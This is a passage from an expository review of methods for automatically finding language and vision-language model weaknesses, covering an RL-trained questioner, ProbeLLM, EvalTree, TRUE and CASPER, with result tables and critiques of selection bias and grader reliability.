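ProbeLLM's question writer stays the same throughout the search. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained their question writer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

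The "questioner" sees a photograph and writes questions about it, the model under test answers them, and a third model checks that each question is valid and whether the answer is right. The reward for a question is

reward = a × (difference from earlier failures + rarity of its opening words) × valid × wrong − b × invalid

where "valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. A question earns points only if it is valid and the tested model gets it wrong. It earns more if it differs from earlier failures on the same photograph. The rarity term is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of stored questions with the same first two words), so if nine stored questions begin with "How many", another one adds only 0.1.

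The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO and a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both the questioner and the model under test.

| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, which adapts its prompts to the model's first answers | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 126 |
| Fine-tuning on known failures, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 109 |

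The figures 126 and 109 count the distinct skills that the valid questions required, whether or not the model answered correctly, although the paper's conclusion presents them as numbers of failures. The researchers had a model list the skills each question required and then clustered the lists. The count also varied with the number of questions the questioner wrote per photograph during training, from 78 with one question to 126 with two and 137 with four.

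The questions became more complicated as training went on. One asked about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model that gets this wrong may have misread the photograph or failed to parse the sentence, so the skill attached to the question may not be the one that failed.

The grading is uncertain as well. Gemini 3 Flash produced the published failure rates, and human judges agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong. The trained questioner leads ConMe by only about 8 points.

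### Why a search overstates the failure rate

When a search looks for failures, its failure rate applies only to the questions it chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the model fails on the topic as a whole. Suppose a model fails on 5% of ordinary time-zone questions and 60% of those that cross midnight, and one in ten time-zone questions crosses midnight. The model's true failure rate on time zones is 10.5%. If a search finds this pattern and spends 70% of its questions on midnight crossings, its measured failure rate will be 43.5%. Unlike the selection effect in image slices, this bias remains even if the researchers count every right answer, because the search oversamples the hard part of the topic.

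When Jain, Yang and colleagues removed both reward terms that encourage variety, the failure rate rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, while the number of skills fell from 126 to 108. The tested model and the photographs were the same, but the questioner had learned to repeat a few kinds of question that made the model fail.

The choice of question writer matters too. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on four models with two different writers, and these were the average failure rates:

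| Tested model | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini did 10 points better than DeepSeek on questions written by Claude and no better on those written by Llama. On programming questions, Gemini's failure rate was 20% with one writer and 71% with the other. The researchers conclude that ProbeLLM is robust to the choice of writer. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to find failures, but the failure rates vary too much between writers to measure how serious a weakness is or to rank models.

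A search also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, because the tested model's correct answers to them are marked as failures. If 6% of the keys are wrong and the overall failure rate is 30%, wrong keys could account for up to a fifth of the apparent failures. They may also explain part of the difference between the two writers, since a weaker writer is likely to make more mistakes in its keys.

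To get an unbiased estimate, a team would have to write new questions from the description alone, without using the model's earlier answers to choose among them, and count all the results. None of the search results above come from such a test.

### Hard topics and weaknesses of one model

A low score may mean only that a topic is hard. EvalTree's usual threshold is a fixed accuracy, so a profile can list abilities that every model lacks. For example, geometry appears among the weak areas of both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. To find out whether a weakness is specific to one model, a team has to compare that model with others on the same questions.

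Jain, Yang and colleagues ran their method on three models. They called a skill universally hard if all three often failed on it, and model-specific if their failure rates on it differed widely.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid questions | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
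| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

The two labels can overlap. Logos are on the list of universally hard skills, and they are also an unusual weakness of the 8B model, the strongest of the three. Its failure rate on logos is 20 points above its overall rate, compared with 9 points for the 3B model and 4 for the 7B.

The comparison is limited because all three models belong to the Qwen series and may share weaknesses that other models don't have. The models also answered different questions, because the questioner adapts to the model it is testing. When a 3B questioner wrote the questions, the 8B model failed on only 23.5% of those about recognising parts of a user interface, so that skill looked model-specific. When a 7B questioner wrote them, the 8B model failed on 50.0%, and the skill was listed as universally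 hard.

### Changing a question to test the explanation

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) edits questions to test why a model fails, which a comparison between models doesn't establish. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones, proposes recurring failure modes such as "overlooking constraints", and merges those that mean the same thing. The method then adds a failure mode to questions the tested model got right, removes it from questions the model got wrong, works out the new correct answers where necessary, and measures how accuracy changes.

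Failure modes can interact, so TRUE uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one mode over all combinations of the others. Suppose there are two modes, A and B, and accuracy is 90% with neither, 60% with only A, 80% with only B and 40% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 points when B is absent and by 40 points when B is present, so A's Shapley value is a drop of 35 points.

In one group of pre-algebra questions, calculating areas had the largest value, 0.37. For code with loops and recursion, updating a variable unconditionally had the largest value, 0.27. Yang repeated the process on random subsets of each group. At least four of the five failure modes usually came up again, but their order of importance was much less stable. Even with 40 questions, the rank correlation was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

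This is a stronger test than asking whether a description fits the failures, because it can show that the explanation has no effect. But while an editor can easily add an area calculation to a question, "overlooking constraints" is something the model does. The editor can only add more constraints, which may make the question harder for any model.

### Different graders and newer versions

A weakness can also come from the grader. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They ranked 64 models at each node, which largely removes the effect of a topic's difficulty. On a node about ethical and inclusive communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much smaller models.

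The node contained many toxic requests. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse them, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. The description correctly identified where GPT-4 lost votes, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 lacked skill in ethical communication. A grader that rewarded refusals could reverse the result.

Evidence on whether described weaknesses persist in newer versions is thinner. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on successive models from two developers:

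| Model | Average failure rate | Groups of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B, May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57% | 16 |

The failure rate and the number of failure groups both fell across successive OpenAI models. Mistral's newest model had a failure rate 24 points lower than its oldest, but the same number of groups. The researchers linked similar failures across versions and found that some groups persisted while others appeared in only one model. GPT-5.2 had a group on hyperfine splitting, a specialised spectroscopy topic, and the researchers take this as a sign that failures become concentrated in narrow fields as models improve.

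However, each search used its own questions, so if a group is missing from a newer model's results, the weakness may be gone or the questions may not have covered it. The searches also had similar limits on the number of questions, so a model that fails less often will have fewer failures to group and will tend to have fewer groups. A direct test would be to write one set of questions for each description and give that same set to every version.

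Software teams rerun the same tests after every update, a practice called regression testing. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *CASPER* to language models that fix bugs in code. They argue that one newly failed task is weak evidence about an update and that an overall score doesn't show which behaviour got worse, so they divide the test tasks into groups.

CASPER forms these groups from ten measurements of how the model worked, such as the share of its steps spent on testing and how often it edited the same file. An evolutionary search tries many ways of dividing the tasks and favours groups in which the measurements are similar and the model either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After an update, the team runs a few tasks from each group. A predictor trained on the old version's records estimates how much the risk of failure has changed, and CASPER ranks the groups so the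 team can test the most affected ones first.

Muse and colleagues report that CASPER's groups were more consistent in their results than those from two clustering methods, and that checking groups in ranked order revealed the worsened ones sooner than checking them in random order. The gain in consistency is partly due to the search optimising for it, and random order is an easy baseline to beat. CASPER doesn't need words to form or rank its groups. A team can use the groups to decide what to retest, but someone would still have to read the tasks in a group to explain what they have in common.
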